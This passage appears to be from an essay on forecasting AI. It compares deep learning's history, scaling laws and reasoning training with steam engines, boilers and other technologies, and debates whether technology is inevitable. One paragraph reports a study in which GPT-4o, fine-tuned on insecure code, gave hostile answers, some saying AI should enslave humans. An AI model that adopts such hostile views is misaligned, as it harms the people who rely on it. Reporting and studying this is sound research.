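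In a transformer, every word gets a score for its relevance to every other word, and the network uses the scores to mix in information from the relevant ones. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". The network has to connect "it" with the road if the word is "wet" and with the chicken if it is "tired". A text of 1,000 words has about a million pairs to score, and doubling its length quadruples the work. But the computer can score all the pairs at once, mostly by matrix multiplication.

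The transformer set a record on a standard test of English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. Its inventors expected it to have other uses and planned to try it on images, audio and video, but they did not describe anything like a chatbot that writes software.

### Testing the hardware lottery

AlexNet and the transformer both owed part of their success to GPUs. Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. One of her examples is a 2012 Google paper that used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another paper reported solving the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

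Engineers had tried to build special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Most suited the logic-based methods that were then popular, and chips for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for their development. Software was also an obstacle, because students of AI learned Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that were good for logic but awkward for neural networks.

This is strong evidence that hardware delayed neural networks, but hardware wasn't the only cause. AlexNet also needed ImageNet's photographs and newer training techniques, including a simpler type of unit that learned faster. LeCun blames prejudice among researchers, who dropped neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would find a good solution.

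It is harder to show that neural networks won without being better. Kernel methods, the main alternative in the 2000s, also rely heavily on matrix multiplication, so GPUs could speed them up too. Kernel methods still lost the ImageNet contest. Neural networks seem to have become competitive because of GPUs and then won because they were more accurate. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

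Her warning may apply better to the present. She writes that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on Google's specialised AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, which could crowd out text diffusion, a method that gradually turns random noise into text. This would be a form of lock-in. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, however, that researchers can also influence hardware. If they write programs for chips that are not yet widely available, they give manufacturers a reason to make them.

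The choice of design may also matter less than it seems. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which convolutional networks and transformers recognised images about equally well when given the same computing power, data and training methods. If so, choosing one over the other resembles settling on a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. But both designs run well on GPUs, so the comparison can't show what researchers might have achieved with a design that doesn't.

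### Abilities that nobody trained separately

A language model is a network trained to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a text. In 2018 OpenAI began building language models from transformers. Its researchers found that GPT-2 (2019) would attempt a summary if they typed "TL;DR:", internet slang for "too long; didn't read", after an article. They had not trained it to summarise, but its training text presumably included many web pages on which a summary followed those letters.

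GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. In OpenAI's test, it got all the two-digit additions right and 80 percent of the three-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit additions right and almost none of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the test's three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

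Dhar reports a conjecture by Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher, that predicting the next word happened to be just the right difficulty. A network must learn a great deal about the world to do it well. Researchers had worked on next-word prediction for decades as an aid to speech recognition and translation, so this was another part borrowed from elsewhere.

### What scaling laws forecast

OpenAI made GPT-3 so large partly because its researchers had found a trend. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's *loss* depends on its size, its data and the amount of computing used in training. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. When data and computing were plentiful, the loss fell with the number of parameters $N$ as

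$$L = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. This has the same form as Wright's law. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$, a fall of 5 percent.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers how to spend a larger budget. With ten times as much computing, they should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their formula, for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, was

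$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having limited parameters and limited data.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To test the new rule, it trained Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so the two cost about the same. For Chinchilla the formula gives

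$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94$$

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss by the formula | Score on an exam covering 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.99 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.94 | 67.5% |

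Chinchilla was better. The exact numbers are less certain, because Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published formula fitted DeepMind's own data poorly. Their corrected version still favours Chinchilla, but by less than half as much. The trend was therefore more reliable than the first advice people drew from it, and in the meantime several laboratories had built models too large for their data.

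The table also shows how little one can infer about a model's abilities from its loss. A model with a loss of 1.99 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.6 percent, and one with a loss of 1.94 gives it about 14.4 percent. Nobody could have calculated from this difference that the exam score would rise by 7.5 points, or in which subjects it would rise.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more ambitious attempt at prediction. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the success rate on a set of programming problems. But on one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

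Some jumps in ability may come from the way people score tests. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, point out that a sum counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $q$, independently of the others, then as $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance that the whole answer is right rises from 3 percent to 33 percent to 77 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked much smoother. Partial credit helps forecasters mainly when they know in advance which ability to track, and a partly correct sum is still of little use to someone who needs the right answer.

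### From next-word prediction to reasoning

Models that predicted text well were often bad at following instructions. The remedy came from robotics and games. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing people two short clips of its movements and asking which looked better. The method is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. OpenAI later used the same idea to train language models on people's preferences between answers, which led to ChatGPT in 2022.

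The same year, Kojima and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised a model's score on one test from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. The model had already been on sale for months, and the researchers did not change its weights.

Developers then began to train models to reason in steps. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It solved 74 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 12 percent for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI kept most of the method secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1*:

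1. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer is known.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting.)
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If four of 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution scores $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$.
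4. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring solutions more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely.

DeepSeek applied this to a model that had been given no worked examples of the kind of reasoning the company wanted. The model's score on the same competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70. The model began to write much longer solutions, check its steps and go back when an approach failed, although the reward depended only on the answer and its format. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, which made the reasoning hard to read.

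Developers had planned this advance more than the earlier ones. They wanted better reasoning, so they chose a method that had already worked for board games and applied it to problems with checkable answers. The particular behaviors the model learned were still a surprise.

### The "alchemy" exchange

By then, researchers had been arguing for years about how much of this they ought to understand. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, received a prize at the field's main conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy", meaning that researchers relied on tricks that worked but that they could not explain. He granted that alchemists had made useful discoveries, and thought such methods good enough for a photo-sharing service but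 not for systems used in health care or public debate.

LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple problems until a complicated one becomes important in practice. His examples were the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He said complaining about deep learning was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot". He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because it had once led researchers to abandon neural networks.

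In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and sped up progress. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let researchers explain to one another, and to newcomers, why their methods worked. He said he was not asking for mathematics for its own sake.

LeCun's "almost always" is too strong. Physicists understood the laser and the nuclear chain reaction before anyone built a device. Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves before Hertz produced them, and Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, nine years before engineers finished ENIAC. Even Newcomen used the science of air pressure. But LeCun needs only the weaker claim that people can build and improve something without a theory of how it works, and the Cornish engines show this. A Quanta Magazine (2021) column that sided with him added that the theory those engines helped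 to inspire now covers all physical processes.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of machine learning, objected in VentureBeat that engineers of the past built on natural science. He said a dam designer can rely on the same theory whatever the dam's size, whereas nobody has such a theory for large language models. He is right about modern dams, but steam engine builders lacked such a theory, and Triewald's 36-inch engine broke down because nobody could calculate how to enlarge the parts.

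### Boiler explosions

LeCun's precedents don't address Rahimi's worry about safety in health care, and one of them, the steam engine, shows what could go wrong.

In 1803 one of Trevithick's high-pressure boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. He then fitted his boilers with a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt if the water ran low. Other builders and operators were less careful. An American government report recorded 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people.

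Engineers could already calculate how strong a sound boiler needed to be. In a cylinder of radius $r$ with walls of thickness $t$, steam at pressure $p$ stretches the metal with a stress of

$$\frac{pr}{t}$$

A boiler six feet across, with walls three eighths of an inch thick and steam at 40 pounds per square inch, has a stress in its walls of $40 \times 36 / 0.375 = 3{,}840$ pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron could withstand more than ten times that. The formula was correct, but it left out most of the ways real boilers failed, including rust, bad rivets, jammed valves and operators who let the water fall too low.

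Things were made worse by a popular belief that overheated metal split the water into gases, including hydrogen, which then exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, tested this theory with federal funding. It found no support for it and traced explosions to ordinary causes, such as excessive pressure and metal weakened by heat. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests, licensed engineers and regular inspections.

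So people could build boilers without theory, but a great many died for lack of knowledge about how boilers fail, which thermodynamics did not provide. In 1865, 15 years after Clausius's work, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. Safety came mostly from experiments, standards and inspectors. The Franklin Institute's work was much closer to Rahimi's "simple experiments" than to Carnot's ideal engine, which suggests that AI could become a good deal safer before anyone has a complete theory of it.

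This route depends on learning from failures, and boilers failed often, one at a time, and left wreckage to examine. Cryptography is a less reassuring comparison. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. A cipher could seem to work every day while an enemy was reading the messages, and its users would learn nothing about this from experience. AI systems also face people who look for weaknesses, so a long record of ordinary use is weak evidence that a system is safe.

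### The state of theory in 2026

More than eight years after Rahimi's speech, Simon and colleagues still describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science". They are theorists who believe a proper theory is coming, which makes their account of how little theory contributes today more credible. Developers still find most of their methods by trial and error and make little use of theory in their daily work.

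Theorists have made some useful progress on choosing the learning rate, which sets how far a network's weights move at each training step. The best value used to change with the size of the network, and trying several values on a very large model is prohibitively expensive. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network's settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider. Developers can now tune a small model and use the result for a large one, whereas Triewald had no similar method for his engine.

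Elsewhere, theory explains part of what researchers observe. Suppose that the loss near its lowest point has the shape of a bowl, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom and $\lambda$ measures how sharply the sides curve. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of training moves the network from $x$ to

$$x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

If the curvature $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, every step overshoots the bottom and ends farther away than it began. In experiments where each step used all the training data, the curvature rose to about $2/\eta$ and hovered there while the loss kept falling, although one would expect training to go well below this limit and fail above it. Theorists have since explained that the curvature stays there because overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, but they cannot yet explain why it rises in realistic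 networks.

The gaps are larger for the things a forecaster most wants to know. No theory can reliably predict the exponents in the scaling laws, such as Hoffmann's 0.34 and 0.28, from the data and the design of the network. Developers have to measure them, much as Smeaton measured the best proportions for an engine. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a "feature", the basic unit in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to identify the mechanisms inside a trained network. People who inspect AI models can read every weight but don't yet know which combinations to worry about, whereas boiler inspectors knew to measure pressure and plate thickness.

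Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect theory to solve within a decade. They hope to solve these problems themselves, and they note that researchers have been seeking such a theory for decades. Their best reason for optimism is that experiments are unusually easy, since a researcher can record everything that happens inside a network and run the training again.

### How planned AI is now

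The spending on deep learning is clearly planned. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies planned to spend 77 percent more that year than in 2025. The total has probably risen since, because Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both raised their plans in July, Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Not all of this is for AI, and some of it goes abroad, but $725 billion is more than 2 percent of a year's American GDP, compared with about 1 percent, spread over several years, for the atomic bomb.

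AI laboratories also announce what they intend to build, whereas Newcomen had no such distant goal. OpenAI, for example, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

But a target of this kind specifies an ability and leaves the design open. The physicists who built the atomic bomb knew which reaction would release the energy, but OpenAI has no theory of what sort of network, trained on what data, would make a competent researcher. Its staff therefore have to try things and compare the results. AI development now looks more like the chip industry when it followed roadmaps, which covered the chips but not how people would use them.

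The planned inputs allow some reliable forecasts. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would need a hundred times the computation, and its loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.81. That halves the part of the loss that developers can reduce. A company can budget for this years ahead if it can find enough text and electricity.

Uses have been harder to foresee, even for AI companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", based on a type of model that had been available to customers for months. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and OpenAI had to ration access because it did not have enough computers.

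Unwanted behaviour has been even harder to predict. In 2025 Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples containing only computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes including the claim that AI should enslave humans. A few months later, researchers at OpenAI traced much of the effect to a pattern of activity inside the model that also appeared when it processed the words of villains.

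## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases, from the steam engine to deep learning, on the four questions a forecaster may ask. Some entries are judgement calls.

| Technology | Did it work before there was a theory? | How regular was improvement? | Did people foresee the design and main use? | Time until a wide economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
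| Steam engine | Mostly: builders understood air pressure but not heat | Irregular, though duty doubled about every 21 years on average | Pumping yes, railways no | 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent |
| Electric motor | No, the basic physics came first | Unclear | Turning shafts yes, redesigned factories no | About 40 years after the first power stations |
| Computers and chips | No, Turing's theory came nine years before ENIAC | Very regular for transistor counts, but clock speeds stalled after 2004 | No | About 50 years after ENIAC, or under 40 by Crafts's count |
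| QWERTY keyboard | Yes | The layout hardly changed after 1873 | No | Nobody has measured it separately |
| Light-water reactor | No | American costs generally rose | The Navy chose it for submarines, and power stations inherited it | Confined to electricity supply |
| Solar panel | Mostly no | Fairly regular, about 10 percent cheaper each year after 1980 | Remote power yes, suburban roofs no | More than 50 years |
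| Atlantic telegraph | Partly: its engineers disagreed about how signals travel | A huge jump, then eight years without a cable | Yes | Eight years to a lasting service |
| Penicillin | Yes | A lost decade, then rapid progress | Only in part | About 15 years to wide medical use |
| Atomic bomb | No | An enormous jump, then rapid growth | Yes | Its effect was military |
| Deep learning | Yes | Regular for loss, uneven for particular abilities | No | Still open |

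Only the column on design and use shows a strong pattern. People often foresaw a technology's first use but usually missed the use that made it important. The Atlantic telegraph and the atomic bomb are the clearest exceptions. In both cases, somebody wanted one specific result and paid for the whole project to get it.

Theory came before the technology in about half of the cases. The other half show that inventors can build a technology without a theory of how it works, but the cases give no useful base rate for whether the theory of a new technology will come first.

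Improvement was steadiest where many firms made large numbers of the same product, as with chips and solar panels. Engineers could make thousands of units and learn a little from each one. Reactors don't fit this explanation well, because their cost rose even as American utilities built dozens of them.

How long a technology took to affect the economy seems to depend mostly on how much its users had to change. Electric motors gave their full benefit only in redesigned factories, while doctors could prescribe penicillin as soon as they could get it. Ten cases are too few to establish this pattern, but it is a reason to ask how much a firm would have to reorganise to use AI.

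### Simultaneous invention

Inventors usually missed the most important uses of their work, but this doesn't prove that history could have gone differently. Newcomen did not foresee railways, but perhaps any society with steam engines would have built them sooner or later. The main evidence for this view is that several people have often invented the same thing at about the same time.

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries of this kind. Kelly (2010) quotes two of their examples: the steamboat, claimed by five men, and the electric railway, claimed by at least six. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. Ogburn reasoned that existing inventions must be what makes new ones possible, because culture accumulates quickly while human biology changes very slowly.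 *Social Change*, an analysis of his theory, calls the existing culture the "mother of invention". But Ogburn and Thomas also thought nobody could know an invention in advance, so an invention that is inevitable in their sense may still be impossible to forecast.

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that the ones needing special explanation are those only one person made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who kept many of his findings to himself. Other people made the same discoveries independently.

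A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. The economist Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collected studies that try to count both:

- In 1966, 1.2 percent of 1,947 academic scientists said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.
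- Structural biologists register nearly every protein structure they solve. For 2.9 percent of proteins, more than one team had worked on the problem independently.
- About 0.02 percent of American patents between 1996 and 2012 led to a formal decision on who had invented something first.

Suppose that a scientist drops a project, and that in each later year there is a chance $s$ that somebody else publishes the result. The chance that nobody does so within twenty years is

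$$(1-s)^{20}$$

If $s$ is 2 to 3 percent, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that the result is still missing after twenty years. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If $s$ is 10 percent for an important idea, the chance that it is still missing after twenty years falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the central discoveries would probably be made anyway, but lesser ones might not be. He worries most about discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

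*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) looks only at important inventions, about 190 of them from a Wikipedia list covering 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them (55 percent), Potter found at least a serious attempt or a workable description by somebody else. For 72 (38 percent), more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The legal scholar Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant technologies have simultaneous or nearly simultaneous inventors, which looks too strong given Potter's count. Lemley adds that the exceptions often began with a laboratory accident, which fits the case of penicillin.

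Even frequent cases of simultaneous invention don't show that history has a fixed course. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, lived in the same country and drew on the same science. Their filings show that the telephone was within reach by then, but not that a society with other interests would have reached that point at the same time, or at all.

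Wars provide a slightly better test, because they separate people who would otherwise read one another's work. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell 85 percent from their prewar share. The two sides' papers, judged by their titles, became less alike every year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics also grew apart during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar ones. But after the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians did not publish many more papers or receive many more citations. The two communities may have shared the most important ideas while missing details of each other's work.

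### A large space of possible technologies

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks what would happen if history started again shortly after humans evolved. He takes the thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who expected any rerun of evolution to produce radically different forms of life.

His case for strong path dependence starts with the number of possible inventions. Many technologies combine existing ones, and the number of combinations grows extremely fast. With 100 components to choose from, there are

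$$\binom{100}{5} \approx 75 \text{ million}$$

ways to pick five, and about $10^{30}$ ways to pick a set of any size. People can try only a tiny fraction of these, and their search is somewhat haphazard. Of the designs they do find, a few get an early lead, often by accident, and the lead then reinforces itself, as it did for QWERTY. A different history could have explored different combinations and favoured different leaders.

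Clancy sees several limits to this argument. The number of combinations matters less if very few of them are useful. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, so people can discover them by many routes. Inventors can also look ahead and dismiss hopeless ideas, which evolution can't do. He concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds would probably appear eventually.

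Some economic models support the last point. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes models in which people combine random objects and occasionally notice a useful result. Suppose that people try every pair of objects in each generation, and one pair in a thousand yields something new. Ten objects make 45 pairs, so a new invention appears about once in 22 generations. A thousand objects make 499,500 pairs, which yield about 500 inventions per generation. In such a model, a long period of near stagnation ends in an explosion of inventions, whatever institutions the society has. *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026) argues that the core of such a model leaves no room for human agency. These models are also of little help in dating the explosion, because small changes in the assumed success rate can move it by centuries.

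### Is the future of AI already written?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take a much stronger position than Clancy. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed roughly which technologies we will develop, in what order and in what way. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs.

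They offer two kinds of evidence, simultaneous invention and convergence between isolated societies. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, street grids, money, professional armies and tax officials, as the Spanish did. In AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

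Barnett and colleagues also address apparent counterexamples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. In their view, efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. They think AI that replaces workers will do so, because a robot can clean a room with nobody there, while a better vacuum cleaner still needs someone to operate it. They conclude that full automation is inevitable.

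Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations shared. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, uses the wheel to answer the argument about isolated societies. The Aztecs made wheeled toys but not carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows. The example shows that a society can leave a useful idea unused for a very long time. It is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole, since wheeled transport appeared elsewhere.

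Drago has a better argument about AI itself. Google published the design of the transformer when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with money from donors who expected no return, and most of its staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. If these people had chosen differently, today's investment boom might have come years later. Barnett and colleagues could accept this, since they allow for delay. But a delay can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Drago wants developers to build defences against cyberattacks before better tools for attack, and even if both will arrive eventually, that is no reason not to.

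*Human agency at stake* summarises and disputes another reply, that a few people and events have far more influence than the rest, so technological paths diverge. In 1983, for instance, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. A different decision might have led to nuclear war. One person could therefore have stopped technological progress for a long time, though it is less clear that individuals often redirect it. There is more evidence that social context does. Chinese printers had movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed China much less than it changed Europe, partly because a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters.

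Drago also objects that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people abandoned must not have been important. He is right if they judge a technology's advantage only after people have abandoned it. They could avoid this by saying beforehand which technologies offer a quick and overwhelming advantage, and then seeing whether anyone stops them. Human cloning shows why the timing matters. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, quotes the physicist Richard Seed, who declared in 1998 that "cloning is inevitable" and that someone else would do it if he did not. Seed was as confident as Mechanize's defenders are, but nobody has credibly cloned a human in the 28 years since. Barnett and colleagues reasonably reply that cloned people would take decades to provide any advantage, so one generation is too short a test.

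### Are capabilities easier to predict than designs and dates?

Clancy's trunk-and-branches analogy suggests a compromise in which broad capabilities may be predictable but designs, dates and institutions are not. The cases support much of this, with important exceptions.

Capabilities are easiest to predict when many people already want them and the basic science exists. Inventors were trying to make writing machines, electric lights and aircraft long before any of these worked well. The atomic bomb was harder to predict because physicists did not generally think it plausible until about 1939. A careful forecaster in 1930 would probably not have expected anyone to build one by 1950.

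Designs are usually harder to forecast. In the 1880s Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different kinds of steam turbine within two years of each other. But Hall and Héroult used the same chemical process in the same year, probably because few processes would have worked. A forecaster should therefore expect different inventors to arrive at the same design mainly when few designs would work. The rival reactors and keyboards show that people often have several workable options.

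The transistor shows how difficult it can be to predict when a technology will arrive. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, but the materials of the time almost certainly made a working one impossible. Bell Labs came across his patent when it filed its own in 1948. Someone who knew in 1926 that the world would eventually get a transistor would still have had no good way to tell whether it would take five years or fifty.

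Clancy's figures illustrate the same point. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, it will almost certainly be discovered eventually, but the 80 percent interval for the wait is one to 22 years. Dates are easier to forecast when a steady trend is approaching a known threshold, as when the range of rockets was approaching the width of the Atlantic.

Institutions seem the least predictable. Cornish mines published their engines' performance while Boulton and Watt relied on a patent, and France uses a different keyboard from the United States. Mechanize's conclusion depends on institutions as well as capabilities. Even if we knew that machines will be able to do every job, we would not know which jobs governments will reserve for people or who will own the machines.

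A weakness of the compromise is that the prediction can hardly fail if the capability is broad enough. "Computers will do more office work" was a safe forecast in 1950 and still is. To test the idea fairly, a forecaster would have to write down a capability specific enough for someone else to judge, such as software that keeps a small firm's accounts for a year without help.

### Airships, supersonic airliners and selection bias

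Most of the technologies in the table are well known because they succeeded. This creates *selection bias*, where the way people choose cases affects the answer. *Electrification, Refrigerators, and the Social Construction of Technology* (2016) quotes the science writer Alice Bell, who says the history of technology is in many respects "a history of failed machines". Potter's count of inventions has the same bias because it draws on Wikipedia's list, which includes only inventions with a lasting effect.

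Airships failed even though they worked and had customers. The *Graf Zeppelin* flew round the world in 1929 and carried paying passengers between Germany and Brazil during the 1930s. In May 1937 the *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey, 36 people died, and passenger airships did not recover. Aeroplanes were improving quickly by then, and in 1939 flying boats began carrying passengers across the Atlantic.

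Supersonic airliners got further technically but not commercially. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at about 1,350 miles an hour, but only 14 entered airline service. The United States cancelled its own project in 1971, and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. The Douglas DC-3, new in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles an hour. If speeds had kept rising after 1976 at the same growth rate as between those two aircraft, the fastest airliners would have reached about 4,900 miles an hour by 2003. Instead, Concorde retired that year and the top airliner speed fell by more than half.

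Suppose the question is whether a technology that works and has customers will go on to change the economy. Steam, electricity and computers all did, so Laplace's rule gives the next one an 80 percent chance. Adding airships and supersonic airliners makes it three successes out of five:

$$\frac{3+1}{5+2} \approx 57\%$$

Including the two failures lowers the estimated chance of a large economic effect, but it raises the estimated chance of a long delay if "slow" includes technologies that never raise productivity noticeably. The count of slow technologies then rises from three out of three to five out of five, and the estimate from 80 to 86 percent.

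The true share of successes could be much lower than 57 percent, because nobody has a complete list of failures. Imagine 100 working technologies, of which 20 eventually change the economy. If historians remember 90 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, they will write about 18 successes and eight failures. A forecaster who relies on their books would put the success rate at 69 percent instead of 20. In general,

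$$\text{remembered odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{\text{share of successes remembered}}{\text{share of failures remembered}}$$

The last fraction is 9 in this example. Nobody knows its real value, and it probably varies with the kind of technology. Even Farmer and Lafond's test of cost trends left out the technologies that had not clearly improved.

A design can fail while the capability it provided survives. The Technium's *Ratcheting Up Autonomy* argues that societies very rarely give up a working technology without replacing it with something superior. Airships fit this well, since aeroplanes took over long-distance air travel. Concorde fits less well, because its passengers had to go back to slower aircraft, although most travellers had always preferred the cheaper ticket. An AI forecaster may therefore want two base rates, a low one for the survival of a particular design or product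 and a higher one for the survival of the capability it provides.

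## Whether AI belongs with these technologies

Base rates from steam, electricity and computers are useful for forecasting AI only if AI is the same kind of technology. People who think it isn't usually give one of three reasons: AI may speed up invention, including the invention of better AI; it spreads as software over existing networks; or it may come to replace human labour in general, not just in particular tasks. Each could make AI affect the economy sooner or more than the older cases suggest.

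### AI as a method of invention

AI may be able to do research, whereas a steam engine could do little to help anyone design the next engine. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the Industrial Revolution did not bring rapid productivity growth in the short run. Its essence was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run. He thinks AI could do the same if it makes research and development more productive.

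Crafts still counts AI as a general-purpose technology and expects a delay before it raises productivity. In the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he predicts a shorter delay than for steam or electricity, because Western societies now have better science, spend more on research and have more sophisticated capital markets. His historical evidence supports a larger effect more clearly than an earlier one, because British productivity grew slowly while people were developing the new method of invention and sped up only afterwards.

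In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that even in their most extreme scenario, faster research would raise output per worker by well under 1 percent by 2030. The gain is small because research still depends on physical work that AI can't speed up, and new ideas take time to accumulate. They call the estimate a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some ways AI could improve itself.

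### When research speeds itself up

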